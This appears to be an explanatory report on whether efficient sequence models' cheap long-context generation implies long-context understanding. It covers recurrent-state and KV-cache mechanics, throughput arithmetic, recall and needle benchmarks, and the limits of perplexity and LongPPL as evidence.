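# Does fast long-context generation in efficient sequence models show long-context understanding?

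## The claim, and the models it is made about

Language models work on text as a sequence of tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model predicts the next token from the tokens before it, appends it, and repeats. The user's prompt and the text the model has written so far make up its context. The Transformer, the standard architecture since 2017, uses full attention, which lets the model draw on every earlier token when it generates a new one. Each new token therefore takes slightly more computation than the one before. Efficient sequence models are architectures in which the computation per generated token stays constant, or grows far more slowly than with full attention, as the sequence gets longer.

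Long sequences matter because useful text, such as a software repository or the full log of an AI agent's work, can run to millions of tokens. Developers of efficient models have therefore tended to present length as a main advantage. Gu and Dao (2023) introduced one of the best-known designs in *Mamba*, listing as benefits constant time per generated token, no stored record of earlier tokens, and quality that kept improving on real data up to sequences a million steps long. The million-step results on real data came from audio and DNA, not prose. A current example is Subquadratic's December 2 announcement, *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), of a model that accepts four million tokens. The company states that compute per token is the same at any length, and that this makes it practical to reason directly over entire codebases.

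Those are claims about cost and about how much text a model accepts. It is easy to hear them as a claim about understanding.

### The inference in four steps

Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The model generates each token at low cost, however long the sequence is.
2. Its long output is fluent, and its prediction error on long text stays low.
3. So it retains information from the whole sequence.
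4. So it can use that information to answer questions.

Few people would endorse the argument in this form. Gu and Dao did not, and wrote in the same paper that a recurrent model's effectiveness depends on how well its finite memory has compressed the context. Subquadratic also reports three kinds of evidence separately: speed figures, a score of 92.6% at four million tokens on RULER (a suite of synthetic tests, mostly of finding things in long inputs), and a score of 68% on LongBench v2, which tests reasoning over long documents. People conflate the claims later, when they say that a model "handles" four million tokens and use that one verb for all four lines.

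Each line needs its own evidence, because researchers have found models that satisfy the earlier ones and fail the later ones.

Fast generation need not be fluent. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran Llama-2-13B, a Transformer, on a 65,000-token book and let it keep only the most recent 1,024 tokens. This limited the computation per token, but the model predicted the text very badly, with a perplexity of 5,158. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error per token, and a perplexity of 5 means roughly that the model is as unsure as someone choosing evenly among five tokens. When the model kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40 with the same computation per token.

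Low error does not imply retention either, as the same experiment shows. With that small repair, several families of models went on predicting text stably for four million tokens, though at any moment they had access only to four opening tokens and a short recent window. The content of the opening tokens mattered little, since replacing them with line breaks still gave a perplexity of 5.60. Softmax makes attention weights sum to one, and the models had learned to put the surplus weight on the start of the text. Xiao and colleagues stated that their method does not lengthen the context or improve the model's memory. They also warned that running past the training length, widening the window, and making good use of long text are separate problems, and that progress on one need not bring progress on another.

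Models that don't use sliding windows can fail in this way too. Schmidhuber (2026) reports in *History Replays Itself* that Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model described below, runs at a million tokens but averages 1.7% on six RULER retrieval tasks at that length without an added memory. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) found that some models match Transformers on standard benchmarks but cannot reliably retrieve a fact from 500 tokens of context.

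The last step, inferring that a model can reliably use information because it holds it, also fails. Even a full-attention model, which keeps a record of every token, can fail this way. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, that a longer window does not by itself ensure reliable use of distant evidence. The more records the model has to choose among, the more the irrelevant ones interfere with the relevant one.

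### Three meanings of "long-context generation"

Part of the confusion is that people use "long-context generation" for three different tasks. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, classify them by whether the input, the output, or both are long. Summarizing a long document briefly involves a long input and a short output. Writing a full story from a few keywords involves a short input and a long output. Translating a long document involves a long input and a long output. *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output* (2025) makes a similar distinction, using "long-context models" for those that process extensive input and "long-output" models for those that write long, coherent text.

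Summarizing a long document and writing a long story are more similar computationally than they look. By the time a model writes the fifty-thousandth token of a story, it has almost fifty thousand tokens of context, nearly all of which it generated itself. But the two tasks provide very different evidence of long-context understanding. A reader can check a summary against the document, which someone else wrote. In a story, the model invents the facts and can avoid any it has lost. If it has lost a character's eye color, it can leave that detail out of the rest of the story, and no reader will notice. Translation falls between the two. It requires a long input and a long output, but most sentences depend mainly on one source sentence, plus some names and terms that have to stay consistent.

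*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) defines long-form generation by how many different outputs the model must be able to produce, rather than by how many tokens it generates. A task qualifies if the number of different outputs grows without limit as the problem gets harder. Examples are adding two n-digit numbers, sorting n items, and repairing a program with bugs on n lines. Printing the same paragraph a million times doesn't qualify, because the output is always the same.

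The distinction between long outputs and long inputs matters for the four steps because the argument tends to switch from one to the other halfway. Malach and colleagues focus on long outputs because that is where state space models, one family of efficient models, clearly take fewer resources to run. But people usually want a conclusion about long inputs, such as that the model has read the repository and can answer questions about it. They are then using the model's generation speed as evidence that it understands what it was given.

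### A working definition of understanding

In this report, a model shows long-context understanding when its answers depend correctly on information spread over the input. This definition is based on behavior and leaves open whether anything inside the model counts as understanding in a richer sense.

Suppose a contract defines "delivery date" on page 3, amends the definition on page 180, and sets a penalty for lateness on page 240. To work out what the supplier owes, a model has to use all three pages. If someone edits page 180, the model's answer should change to the right new figure. A model that reads only the last forty pages will fail, and so will one that stops at the definition on page 3.

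Most tests require less than this. The most basic ability they measure is recall, which means returning a fact stated somewhere in the input. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, give the example of a model that reads "Maya left her notebook in the kitchen before heading to work" and should then be able to say where the notebook is. Recall is necessary but far from sufficient for the contract question, so a model that passes a recall test still has to be tested on something harder. A model that fails to recall a fact over some distance can be ruled out, at that distance, for any harder task that needs the same fact.

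The requirement that answers *depend* on the input is easy to overlook, and omitting it inflates scores because a model may already know the answer from training. Lindqvist and Orvieto checked for this with small models of about 340 million parameters, using trivia questions with supporting documents in which they had replaced the answer with a different one. Asked in the usual way, a full-attention model gave the replacement answer 16.4% of the time, and a recurrent model 14.4%. When the researchers instead prompted each model with the four words that came just before the answer in the document, the figures rose to 73.8% and 60.3%. In many of these cases, the recurrent model had therefore retained the information it needed but did not use it when asked the ordinary question.

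The claim that a model "understands a million tokens" is incomplete without a task and an accuracy level. The useful measure is effective context length, the longest input at which the model still does a stated task above a stated accuracy. It can be far shorter than the longest input the model accepts, and it can differ between tasks.

### How full attention keeps the past

A language model runs in two phases, which Xiao and Zhu call prefilling and decoding. In prefilling, the model reads the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the hardware can process them in parallel. In decoding, the model writes the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the tokens before it. For a Transformer, arithmetic usually limits the speed of prefilling, and fetching stored data from memory usually limits the speed of decoding.

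Inside each attention layer, every token produces three lists of numbers, or vectors. The key k describes what the token can be found by. The value v is the content it passes on. The query q describes what the token is looking for. At position t, the layer compares the current query with every key so far and returns a weighted average of the values:

o_t = Σ_i w_{t,i} v_i, where w_{t,i} = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √d)

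Both sums run over positions 1 to t, and d is the number of entries in each key vector. The exponential and the division together form the softmax, which turns raw match scores into positive weights that sum to one and can give a strong match far more weight than weak ones.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model computes them once and stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. Each new token adds an entry in every layer, and each new query attends to every entry in its layer. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and total attention computation grows with the square of that length.

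### How a recurrent state keeps the past

A recurrent model discards each token after using it to update a fixed-size memory, called the recurrent state, from which it computes its output. The state takes up the same space after ten million tokens as after ten, and the next step takes the same amount of computation.

Linear attention gets there by a short piece of algebra, which Lindqvist and Orvieto set out. Remove the softmax, so that the weight on each value is just the match score. Then the output is

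o_t = Σ_i v_i (k_i · q_t) = (Σ_i v_i k_i^T) q_t

The left-hand sum needs every past key and value each time a query arrives. On the right, the part in brackets does not involve the query at all, so the model can keep it as a running total. Each term v_i k_i^T is an outer product, a small table whose entry in row r and column c is the r-th number in v_i times the c-th number in k_i. All the tables have the same shape, so their sum does too. Calling the running total S_t, and adding a way to forget, gives the general form of this memory:

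S_t = S_{t-1} Diag(a_t) + v_t k_t^T, read out as o_t = S_t q_t

Here a_t is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each column of the table, and Diag(a_t) multiplies each column by its number. If every number is 1, nothing fades, and the result is plain linear attention. In many newer models, the numbers depend on the current token, so the content of the text determines how fast older material fades.

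A example that can be worked by hand has two items and two places. Let the key for "notebook" be (1, 0) and the key for "umbrella" (0, 1). Let the value for "kitchen" be (1, 0) and the value for "office" (0, 1). The example assumes that each token carries one whole fact, though in a real model earlier layers would have to assemble the fact from several words. The state is then a table with a column for each item and a row for each place, and it starts out empty.

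| Token | Column factors a_t | Kitchen row of S_t (notebook, umbrella) | Office row of S_t (notebook, umbrella) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The notebook is in the kitchen | (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2. The umbrella is in the office | (0.5, 1) | 0.5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 3. The notebook is now in the office | (1, 1) | 0.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

At the second token, the model halves the notebook column and writes the umbrella's place in its own column. At the third, it adds the notebook's new place to what remains of the old one. The query for the umbrella, (0, 1), then reads the second column and returns (0, 1), which is the office. The query for the notebook, (1, 0), returns (0.5, 1), which is the office plus half of the kitchen vector, because adding the new place doesn't remove the old one.

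The delta rule supplies one. Before writing, it looks up what the state currently returns for the incoming key and subtracts some or all of it. Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced, combines this with fading:

S_t = α_t S_{t-1} (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T

The single number α_t scales down the whole table, β_t sets how completely the new value replaces the old, and I is the identity matrix. With α_t and β_t both equal to 1 for the third token, the old entry of 0.5 disappears and the notebook query returns (0, 1), which is the office alone. The umbrella's column does not change.

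Full attention does no better on this toy problem if it uses only the match scores. The notebook query matches the first and third tokens equally well, and the weighted average is about (0.40, 0.60). But the cache still holds three separate entries, and a trained Transformer also has information about position, so it can learn to prefer the later of two matches. The recurrent model has to resolve the conflict when it updates its state, before it receives the query.

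The example also favors the recurrent model, because the two keys in it do not overlap. A two-column table can hold only two non-overlapping keys. A third key would have to overlap with them, so reading its item would also return parts of the others. Yang and colleagues call this interference "memory collisions", and in a plain linear-attention memory it becomes unavoidable once a sequence has more distinct associations than the keys have dimensions.

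Tan and colleagues distinguish *coverage*, which is how much of the past can influence the memory, from *addressability*, which is whether the model can still select a particular piece of the past on its own. The KV cache has both. A recurrent state can cover the entire sequence, since every token can alter it, but it doesn't keep individual tokens for the model to select. So a recurrent model can process the whole text with constant computation per token, but that doesn't mean it can find any given sentence in the text.

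### The other designs

State space models also have a fixed-size memory, but they come from the mathematics of systems that evolve over time. They update a hidden state by h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t and read it out as y_t = C h_t, where x_t is the current input. In earlier versions A, B and C were the same for every token, so the model could not keep or discard information based on its content. Gu and Dao made B, C and the size of the time step depend on the input, which they call selection. State space models closely resemble linear attention. Yang and colleagues write Mamba-2, the successor to Gu and Dao's model, in the matrix form above, with one fading factor for all columns.

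Sliding-window attention uses the ordinary softmax and cache, but only for the most recent tokens. Inside the window, it is as precise as full attention. Information from older tokens can survive only to the extent that lower layers carried it forward into later tokens. Malach and colleagues therefore group Transformers made up entirely of such layers with recurrent models, as systems with fixed-size memory.

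Sparse attention keeps all or most of the tokens in memory but reads only a few at each step. Some versions select them by a fixed pattern, and others by a learned score for how relevant each token or block seems to the current query. The model can keep every token, but its memory grows with the context, and its answer depends on whether it selects the right entries. SubQ Savant uses sparse attention and selects by content. A good retrieval score for a sparse-attention model is therefore not evidence that a model with a fixed-size state can do the same, though headlines about "efficient" models tend to group the two together.

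Hybrid models mix full-attention layers with recurrent or sliding-window layers, usually with the full-attention layers in the minority. The full-attention layers keep an exact record of the context, while the others use fixed memory and constant compute per token. A hybrid's memory still grows with context length, though more slowly than if every layer used full attention. Because it grows, Malach and colleagues leave hybrids out of their proof about the limits of fixed-memory models. When a hybrid correctly answers a question about page 3, its full-attention layers may have looked up the answer, so the score alone can't show what its recurrent layers retained.

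## What generation speed measures

The first of the four steps is that the model uses little compute to generate each token, however long the sequence is. This is the easiest step to confirm, because a reader can work out by hand why efficient models need less compute on long sequences. By the same arithmetic, a model that has discarded most of its input also needs less compute.

### Latency, throughput and memory

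Engineers describe the efficiency of generation with three numbers. Latency is how long one user waits, first while the model processes the prompt and then for each new token. Throughput is how many tokens per second the hardware produces for all users together. Memory per request is the space one user's sequence occupies, in addition to the model's weights (its learned parameters), which all users share.

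Memory per request largely determines the other two at long lengths. To generate a token, a chip must fetch the weights and the user's entire KV cache from memory. Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 295 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Generating text for a single user needs about one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time.

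The usual remedy is to serve many users in one batch, because the chip can then fetch the weights once and use them for everyone. But every user has a separate cache, and batching does nothing to reduce those reads. If memory reads are the only cost, one step of generation takes roughly

step time ≈ (W + b × C) / B

where W is the size of the weights, b the number of users in the batch, C the cache per user, and B the number of bytes the hardware can fetch per second. Each step yields b tokens, so throughput is b × B / (W + b × C), and no number of users can push it above B / C. The cache also limits b directly, since all the caches have to fit in memory at once. *SPHERICAL KV* (2026) distinguishes these two limits as capacity, when the cache does not fit, and bandwidth, when the hardware cannot read it fast enough.

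### What a million tokens take up

The cache for one sequence takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. A head is one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel. With 16-bit numbers, each token adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, to the cache. The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last is the number of bytes in a 16-bit number. A million tokens need about 131 GB. The weights occupy about 16 GB, so the cache is larger than the weights beyond roughly 122,000 tokens.

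Replacing every attention layer with a recurrent layer whose state is a table of 256 × 4,096 numbers gives 32 tables of 2 MiB each, or 64 MiB in total, at any context length. The attention cache reaches that size at 512 tokens and is almost 2,000 times larger at a million tokens.

The 512-token figure compares storage and isn't a limit on how many tokens the recurrent model can remember. A KV cache uses 128 KiB for every token, even a comma, while a recurrent model could in principle use its 64 MiB to store only the few facts in a book that matter. It could also fill that space with information nobody will ask about, and the size of the memory doesn't show which of these a trained model does.

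What the smaller memory does for speed is easier to predict. Two H100s hold 160 GB and can together fetch about 6.7 TB per second. They have room for the weights and a single million-token cache. Putting these numbers into the formula, and counting the recurrent state twice because the model both reads and rewrites it, gives these upper limits on speed:

| Model at one million tokens | Users at once | Time per token | Total tokens per second |
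|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1 | 22 ms | 46 |
| Recurrent | 1 | 2.4 ms | 415 |
| Recurrent | 100 | 4.4 ms | 23,000 |

On the same hardware, the recurrent model is nine times faster than the other model for a single user and about 500 times faster by total output. A reported speedup therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses. Neither measure depends on whether the models can answer questions about their input.

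The same arithmetic applies to large commercial models. Kimi K3, a hybrid with 2.8 trillion parameters, has 69 recurrent layers and 24 full-attention layers. *Kimi K3*, by the developers of the model-serving program SGLang, puts the model's recurrent state at about 54 MB per request on each chip and its attention cache at about 27 KB per token. At a million tokens, the cache takes about 27 GB per chip, some 500 times as much as the recurrent state. If all 93 layers kept such a cache, it would take about 105 GB. The recurrent layers therefore save a great deal of memory, but the attention layers still account for nearly all the memory K3 uses for a long input.

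### Published speedups and their conditions

In 2023, Gu and Dao reported the best-known early figure, that Mamba had up to five times the throughput of a Transformer of similar size. They gave each model a prompt of 2,048 tokens and had it generate 128 more, on one Nvidia A100, with batches of 1 to 128 sequences. The prompt was only a few pages long, which is short by current standards. The gain came from batching, because Mamba has no KV cache and so many more sequences fit on the GPU at once.

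The larger of the two Mamba models in that benchmark, with 6.9 billion parameters, was untrained, so it could have produced only gibberish. This is legitimate for a speed test, because the time per token depends on the size and layout of the weights and hardly at all on their values. An untrained model can therefore get an excellent speed result.

*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) measured speed and recall on the same trained models. The researchers trained a Transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 1.3 billion parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens. Mamba generated about 26 times as many tokens per second with prompts of 4,096 tokens and outputs of 2,048. It scored 12.9% on a test of extracting stated information from documents, while the Transformer scored 73.2%. Mamba's speed advantage varied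 widely. It read the prompt only 8% faster, and among models of about 360 million parameters, which got longer prompts, it generated only 1.7 times as fast.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid model with 48 billion parameters that alternates three layers of a refined Gated DeltaNet with one layer of full attention. The paper reports up to 75% less KV cache and up to six times the decoding throughput at one million tokens. The cache reduction follows from the design, since three in four layers keep no KV cache.

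The sixfold speedup is the drop in time per output token at a million tokens, from 11.48 to 1.84 milliseconds. It relies on using the freed memory for larger batches, and Zhang and colleagues call it theoretical. With one request at a time, the gain was 2.2 times, and they expect it to level off near three because a quarter of the layers still read a full cache. The hybrid processed a million-token prompt 2.9 times faster than the full-attention model, but prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens at about the same speed. They tested accuracy separately, on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, so the main speed and accuracy results are for different input lengths.

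Efficient models often have no speed advantage on short text. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that linear attention overtakes softmax attention in throughput at about 8,000 tokens. The exact point depends on the hardware, software and architecture.

Software alone can affect generation speed more than the choice of architecture does. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, another serving program, reports that Kimi K3 normally generates 118 tokens per second for one user and up to 370 with speculative decoding. In this technique, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses in one pass. The large model is the same in both cases, so the speedup doesn't show better understanding of the context.

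### A model that keeps only the recent past

Suppose that the 32-layer model in the worked example keeps full attention within a window of 4,096 tokens and discards everything older. Its cache stops growing at 512 MiB. After that, each new token takes the same amount of computation, and the model can keep generating indefinitely. It fully satisfies the first step of the inference. If it also kept the first four tokens, as in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, its text would probably stay fluent as well.

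Only a limited amount of the input can influence such a model. Each layer can carry information forward by at most one window, so 32 layers can carry it at most 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 tokens. If the contract from the earlier example sits at the start of a million-token prompt, changing anything in it, such as the delivery date, the penalty or the supplier's name, can't affect the first token of the answer unless the change falls within the prompt's first four tokens.

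### Sliding windows against converted models

A recurrent state ought to do better than this, since every token can leave some trace in it. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in one popular kind of efficient model. Training a large recurrent model from scratch is expensive, so many researchers instead retrofit an existing Transformer, replacing its softmax attention with linear attention and training it a little further. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues compared retrofitted models with a simple alternative that needs no further training, the original Transformer attending only to the four opening tokens and short recent window that Xiao and colleagues had used.

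The base models had 1.3 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Phi, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. On six standard multiple-choice benchmarks, a window of 64 tokens preserved 99.0% of the original models' average score, and the best conversion method, QRWKV6, preserved 99.1%. Sixty-four tokens is two or three sentences, so these benchmarks evidently require very little context, and a high score on them is weak evidence that a converted model has retained the ability to use information from earlier in its input.

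The same window failed when the model had to write out its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 75.6% with full attention and zero with the 64-token window, presumably because the problem had left the window before the model finished the solution. A 512-token window raised the score to 41.7%, compared with 29.6% for the better of two converted versions.

To test recall, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B with windows of 128, 256 and 512 tokens, and hid one fact in texts of about 500 to 4,000 tokens. They also ran BABILong, which scatters the facts needed for simple reasoning questions through passages from books. The table gives accuracy at 4,000 tokens with a window of 256. LoLCATs is a converted model that combines linear attention with a sliding window of the same size.

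| Test at 4,000 tokens | Full attention | Sliding window | LoLCATs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First needle test | 100% | 14.6% | 2.2% |
| Second needle test | 100% | 13.8% | 8.2% |
| Third needle test | 99.8% | 19.6% | 2.2% |
| BABILong, first five tasks | 60% | 15% | 3% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues summarize the sliding window's advantage on these tests as 2 to 10 times. That roughly fits the results on longer inputs, though individual ratios vary. On the second needle test at 4,000 tokens, with a 512-token window, the sliding window scored 23.0% and LoLCATs 16.6%, a ratio of only 1.4. On short inputs the two often scored about the same, and LoLCATs was slightly ahead on BABILong at 1,000 tokens or fewer. Liger-GLA, another converted model, scored no higher than 8% on any needle test at 4,000 tokens.

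LoLCATs combines the sliding window with a recurrent memory of older text, yet it recalled less than the sliding window alone. The conversion must have damaged something that the extra memory did not make up for. The sliding window also scored low, at 14% to 20%. A 256-token window covers about 6% of a 4,000-token text, so a model with no other access to earlier text would find about 6% of the hidden facts if they were spread evenly. The higher scores suggest that the layers carried some information forward but lost most of it.

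The researchers also tested inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, with windows of 64 to 512 tokens. For all five base models, the 512-token window had the best overall average among the fixed-memory models. On RULER, it scored 18% to 27%, compared with 1% to 19% for the converted models and at least 98% for full attention. Some converted models beat the window on other benchmarks. On BABILong, QRWKV7, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 48.4% at 8,000 tokens, compared with 43.6% for the window, and was narrowly ahead at 16,000. On LongBench, a collection of tasks on long documents, a converted 32-billion-parameter model scored 27.3%, compared with 17.4% for the window.

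In a separate speed test on a small four-layer network, the sliding window was also the fastest method, and its speed stayed nearly constant up to 256,000 tokens. Selecting by generation speed would therefore favor a method designed to discard almost the whole input. Yet the sliding window also had better recall than most of the converted models, so speed is a poor guide to whether recall is good or bad.

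The paper's title is broader than its experiments. The comparison covers retrofitted models, some converted with as few as 20 million tokens of training, and includes no linear-attention model trained from scratch and no hybrid with full-attention layers. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues acknowledge that linear attention needs training from scratch, or extensive retrofitting, to show its advantages. There is older evidence that the ranking can reverse. Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch to recall pairs of symbols and found that Mamba recalled more than sliding-window attention with the same amount of memory.

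## What low prediction error on long text shows

The second step of the inference relies partly on the model's perplexity staying low as the text gets longer. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, give the standard formula. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ_i log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) )

The error on a single token is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.5 if P is 61%, and 5 if P is 0.7%. In this test, the model predicts each token of an existing text instead of generating its own. After each prediction it receives the correct token, even if it predicted a different one.

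Researchers like to plot perplexity against length because the test is easy to run. It works on any long text, requires no written questions, and can be used on models that have not yet learned to follow instructions. The curve also seems to show both whether the model still works beyond its training length and whether it benefits from the extra context. The practice continues in *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026), which measures perplexity at ten lengths from 3,000 tokens, the training length, to 20,000, on the same six text collections that Yang and colleagues used for Gated DeltaNet.

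The curve is much better at answering the first question than the second.

### How lost information disappears in the average

Suppose 1% of the tokens in a long document depend on much earlier text, such as a name or figure from a previous chapter. One model can use that text and another can't, but they predict all the other tokens equally well.

| | With distant memory | Without distant memory |
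|---|---|---|
| Error on the 1% | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Error on the other 99% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average error | 1.985 | 2.030 |
| Perplexity | 7.28 | 7.61 |

The second model has completely lost the distant information, yet its perplexity is only 4.6% higher. Slightly better predictions elsewhere would hide even that difference. If its error on the other 99% were 1.95 instead of 2.0, its average error would be 1.981, lower than the first model's.

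The 1% is close to what researchers find in real documents. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B predict every token in 10,000 government reports of about 32,000 tokens each, once with the full preceding text and once with only about the last 4,096 tokens. The distant text reduced the error by more than 2 and left it below 2 on 1.42% of tokens. The number of such tokens per report ranged from 6 to 7,127, so a perplexity test's sensitivity to distant text depends largely on the choice of documents.

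Distant text does affect the average prediction error, through many small gains as well as a few large ones. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that when the available context doubles, at lengths from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, usually more than 40% of tokens become easier to predict, and fewer become harder. But the many small gains could come from better information about the document's subject and style, which a model can keep even after losing every specific fact.

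*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of the problem for a broad class of Transformers that copy strings of zeros and ones. If a model can copy some endless pattern with certainty, at any length, then for every sufficiently long stretch of that pattern there is another string of the same length that the model copies wrongly. The average error on these other strings approaches zero as they get longer. In the paper's experiments, the pattern was all zeros, and the other string was all zeros with a one at the end. Changing one bit in a very long input hardly changes the model's predictions, so the model writes a zero where the one should be, and the error from that one mistake, divided by the length, approaches zero. The proof depends on properties of Transformers and doesn't carry over directly to recurrent models,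 but their average error is also divided by length.

### Claims that error falls with length

Before this criticism became common, researchers often took lower prediction error on longer text as evidence that a model used its context. In *Long Range Language Modeling via Gated State Spaces*, Mehta, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained a state space model with 192 million parameters on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to 65,000. Between those lengths, perplexity fell from 12.84 to 12.47 on books, from 3.08 to 2.75 on mathematics papers, and from 2.35 to 2.12 on code. They concluded that the model made effective use of context longer than any it had seen in training. They tuned its settings on the books and disclosed that results at long lengths had influenced their choices.

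Average perplexity can fall with sequence length even if a model never uses distant text. A model that starts each sequence with no context predicts the first tokens badly. If it can use only the latest 2,000 tokens, about half the tokens in a 4,000-token sequence have less context than it could use, compared with 3% in a 65,000-token sequence. Its average therefore improves with length, so a falling curve alone doesn't show that a model uses distant text. This effect probably doesn't explain the drop Mehta and colleagues reported, because most of such a gain should appear by 16,000 tokens, and their perplexities had barely changed by then.

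To test Mamba on sequences of up to about a million steps, Gu and Dao trained a separate small model at each of six lengths, from 1,024 to 1,048,576 DNA bases, and kept the total amount of training data fixed. Mamba's perplexity improved with length, while that of HyenaDNA, an earlier efficient model, got worse. Error on piano recordings also fell as they trained on longer sequences, up to about a million audio samples, or one minute of music. These results show that training on longer sequences helped, but they don't show what information helped or whether a model can handle sequences longer than those it was trained on. A minute of piano music usually has the same instrument and room throughout. A model that had picked up only those would predict the next sample better, but might have no record of the opening notes.

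A recent version of the claim avoids the problem of sequence starts. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained on DNA sequences of up to 16 million tokens, and plots its error by position. The error keeps falling at later positions, and the paper takes this as proof that the model "uses" distant context. That is fair if later stretches of DNA are no easier to predict than earlier ones, since the error of a model limited to a short window would then level off. But "uses" could mean that the model finds a particular earlier passage, as answering questions about a contract requires, or only that it has a better estimate of how often certain patterns occur.

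### Perplexity on the tokens that depend on distant text

Fang and colleagues tested whether the problem is perplexity itself or averaging it over all tokens. They used LongEval, a benchmark in which a model must report the number on a named line of a long list. Most of the answer is a set phrase that repeats the question, so the model needs the list only for the number. For two models, at prompt lengths from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the answer had almost no relation to it.

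Ordinary documents don't come with marked answers, so Fang and colleagues had a strong reference model find the equivalent tokens. For each token, it computes

gain_i = log P(x_i | all earlier tokens) − log P(x_i | the latest 4,096 tokens)

A key token must meet two conditions. Its gain must exceed 2, so the distant text makes it more than seven times as likely, and its log probability with the full text must be above −2, a probability of about 14%. The second condition removes tokens that stay hard to predict even with the full text. On LongEval, the two conditions together separated answer tokens from the rest with 98.2% accuracy. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone. In the example above, the key tokens would be the 1%, and LongPPL would be 1.65 for the model with distant memory and 148 for the other.

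They then computed both measures for a range of long-context models on 50 government reports, and compared the results with the models' benchmark scores. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rise in a straight line as perplexity falls.

| Correlation with score on | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

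On LongEval and RULER, models with lower ordinary perplexity tended to score slightly worse. The LongPPL correlations hardly depended on the size of the reference model, and Llama-3.1-8B gave results at least as strong as a model with 72 billion parameters. The reference does have to be a separate model, because LongPPL no longer distinguished good models from bad ones when each model picked its own key tokens.

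Correlations across unrelated models could reflect many differences between them, so a comparison that controls the training is more convincing. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 Transformers of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data, varying only a few design choices, and then trained them further on 64,000-token sequences. Scores on HELMET, a suite of long-input tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at 32,000 tokens. The models' loss, or average prediction error, in the final long-sequence stage explained 6% of the variation in those scores, compared with 29% for loss in the earlier short-sequence stage.

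Bertsch and colleagues found that LongPPL agreed closely with HELMET and RULER, but their full results contain an exception that matters for efficient models. Of the 26 models, 15 were hybrids that used sliding-window attention in three of every four layers. These had higher LongPPL (4.23 to 5.21) than the 11 models with full attention in every layer (3.41 to 3.85). Yet the best hybrid scored 53.7 on HELMET, higher than nine of the 11 full-attention models. LongPPL is therefore safer for comparing models with the same type of attention than for comparing an efficient model with a full-attention one. This may be because the usual reference models are full-attention Transformers, so the key tokens are ones that such models predict easily.

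LongPPL also shares a weakness of perplexity that is unrelated to averaging. Veličković and colleagues point out that perplexity depends on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, as well as on accuracy itself. A model that chooses between two options, is right 80% of the time, and always gives its choice a probability of 80% has a perplexity of 1.65. A model that is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99% has a perplexity of 2.01, which is a worse score even though the model is right more often.

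Despite these limits, measuring perplexity only on selected tokens has become common in work on efficient models. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) evaluates recurrent-attention hybrids with LongPPL and recall tests, and *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) applies LongPPL's selection rule to recurrent models. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) uses LongBench questions and computes perplexity only on the answers, because models without instruction training give poor free-form answers. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu et al., 2026) compares small hybrids whose ordinary loss curves nearly coincide. Their LongPPL scores differed greatly early in training, but the differences shrank as training continued. The ordinary loss was measured on short texts, though, so it was unlikely to reflect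 differences in how well the models remember distant text.

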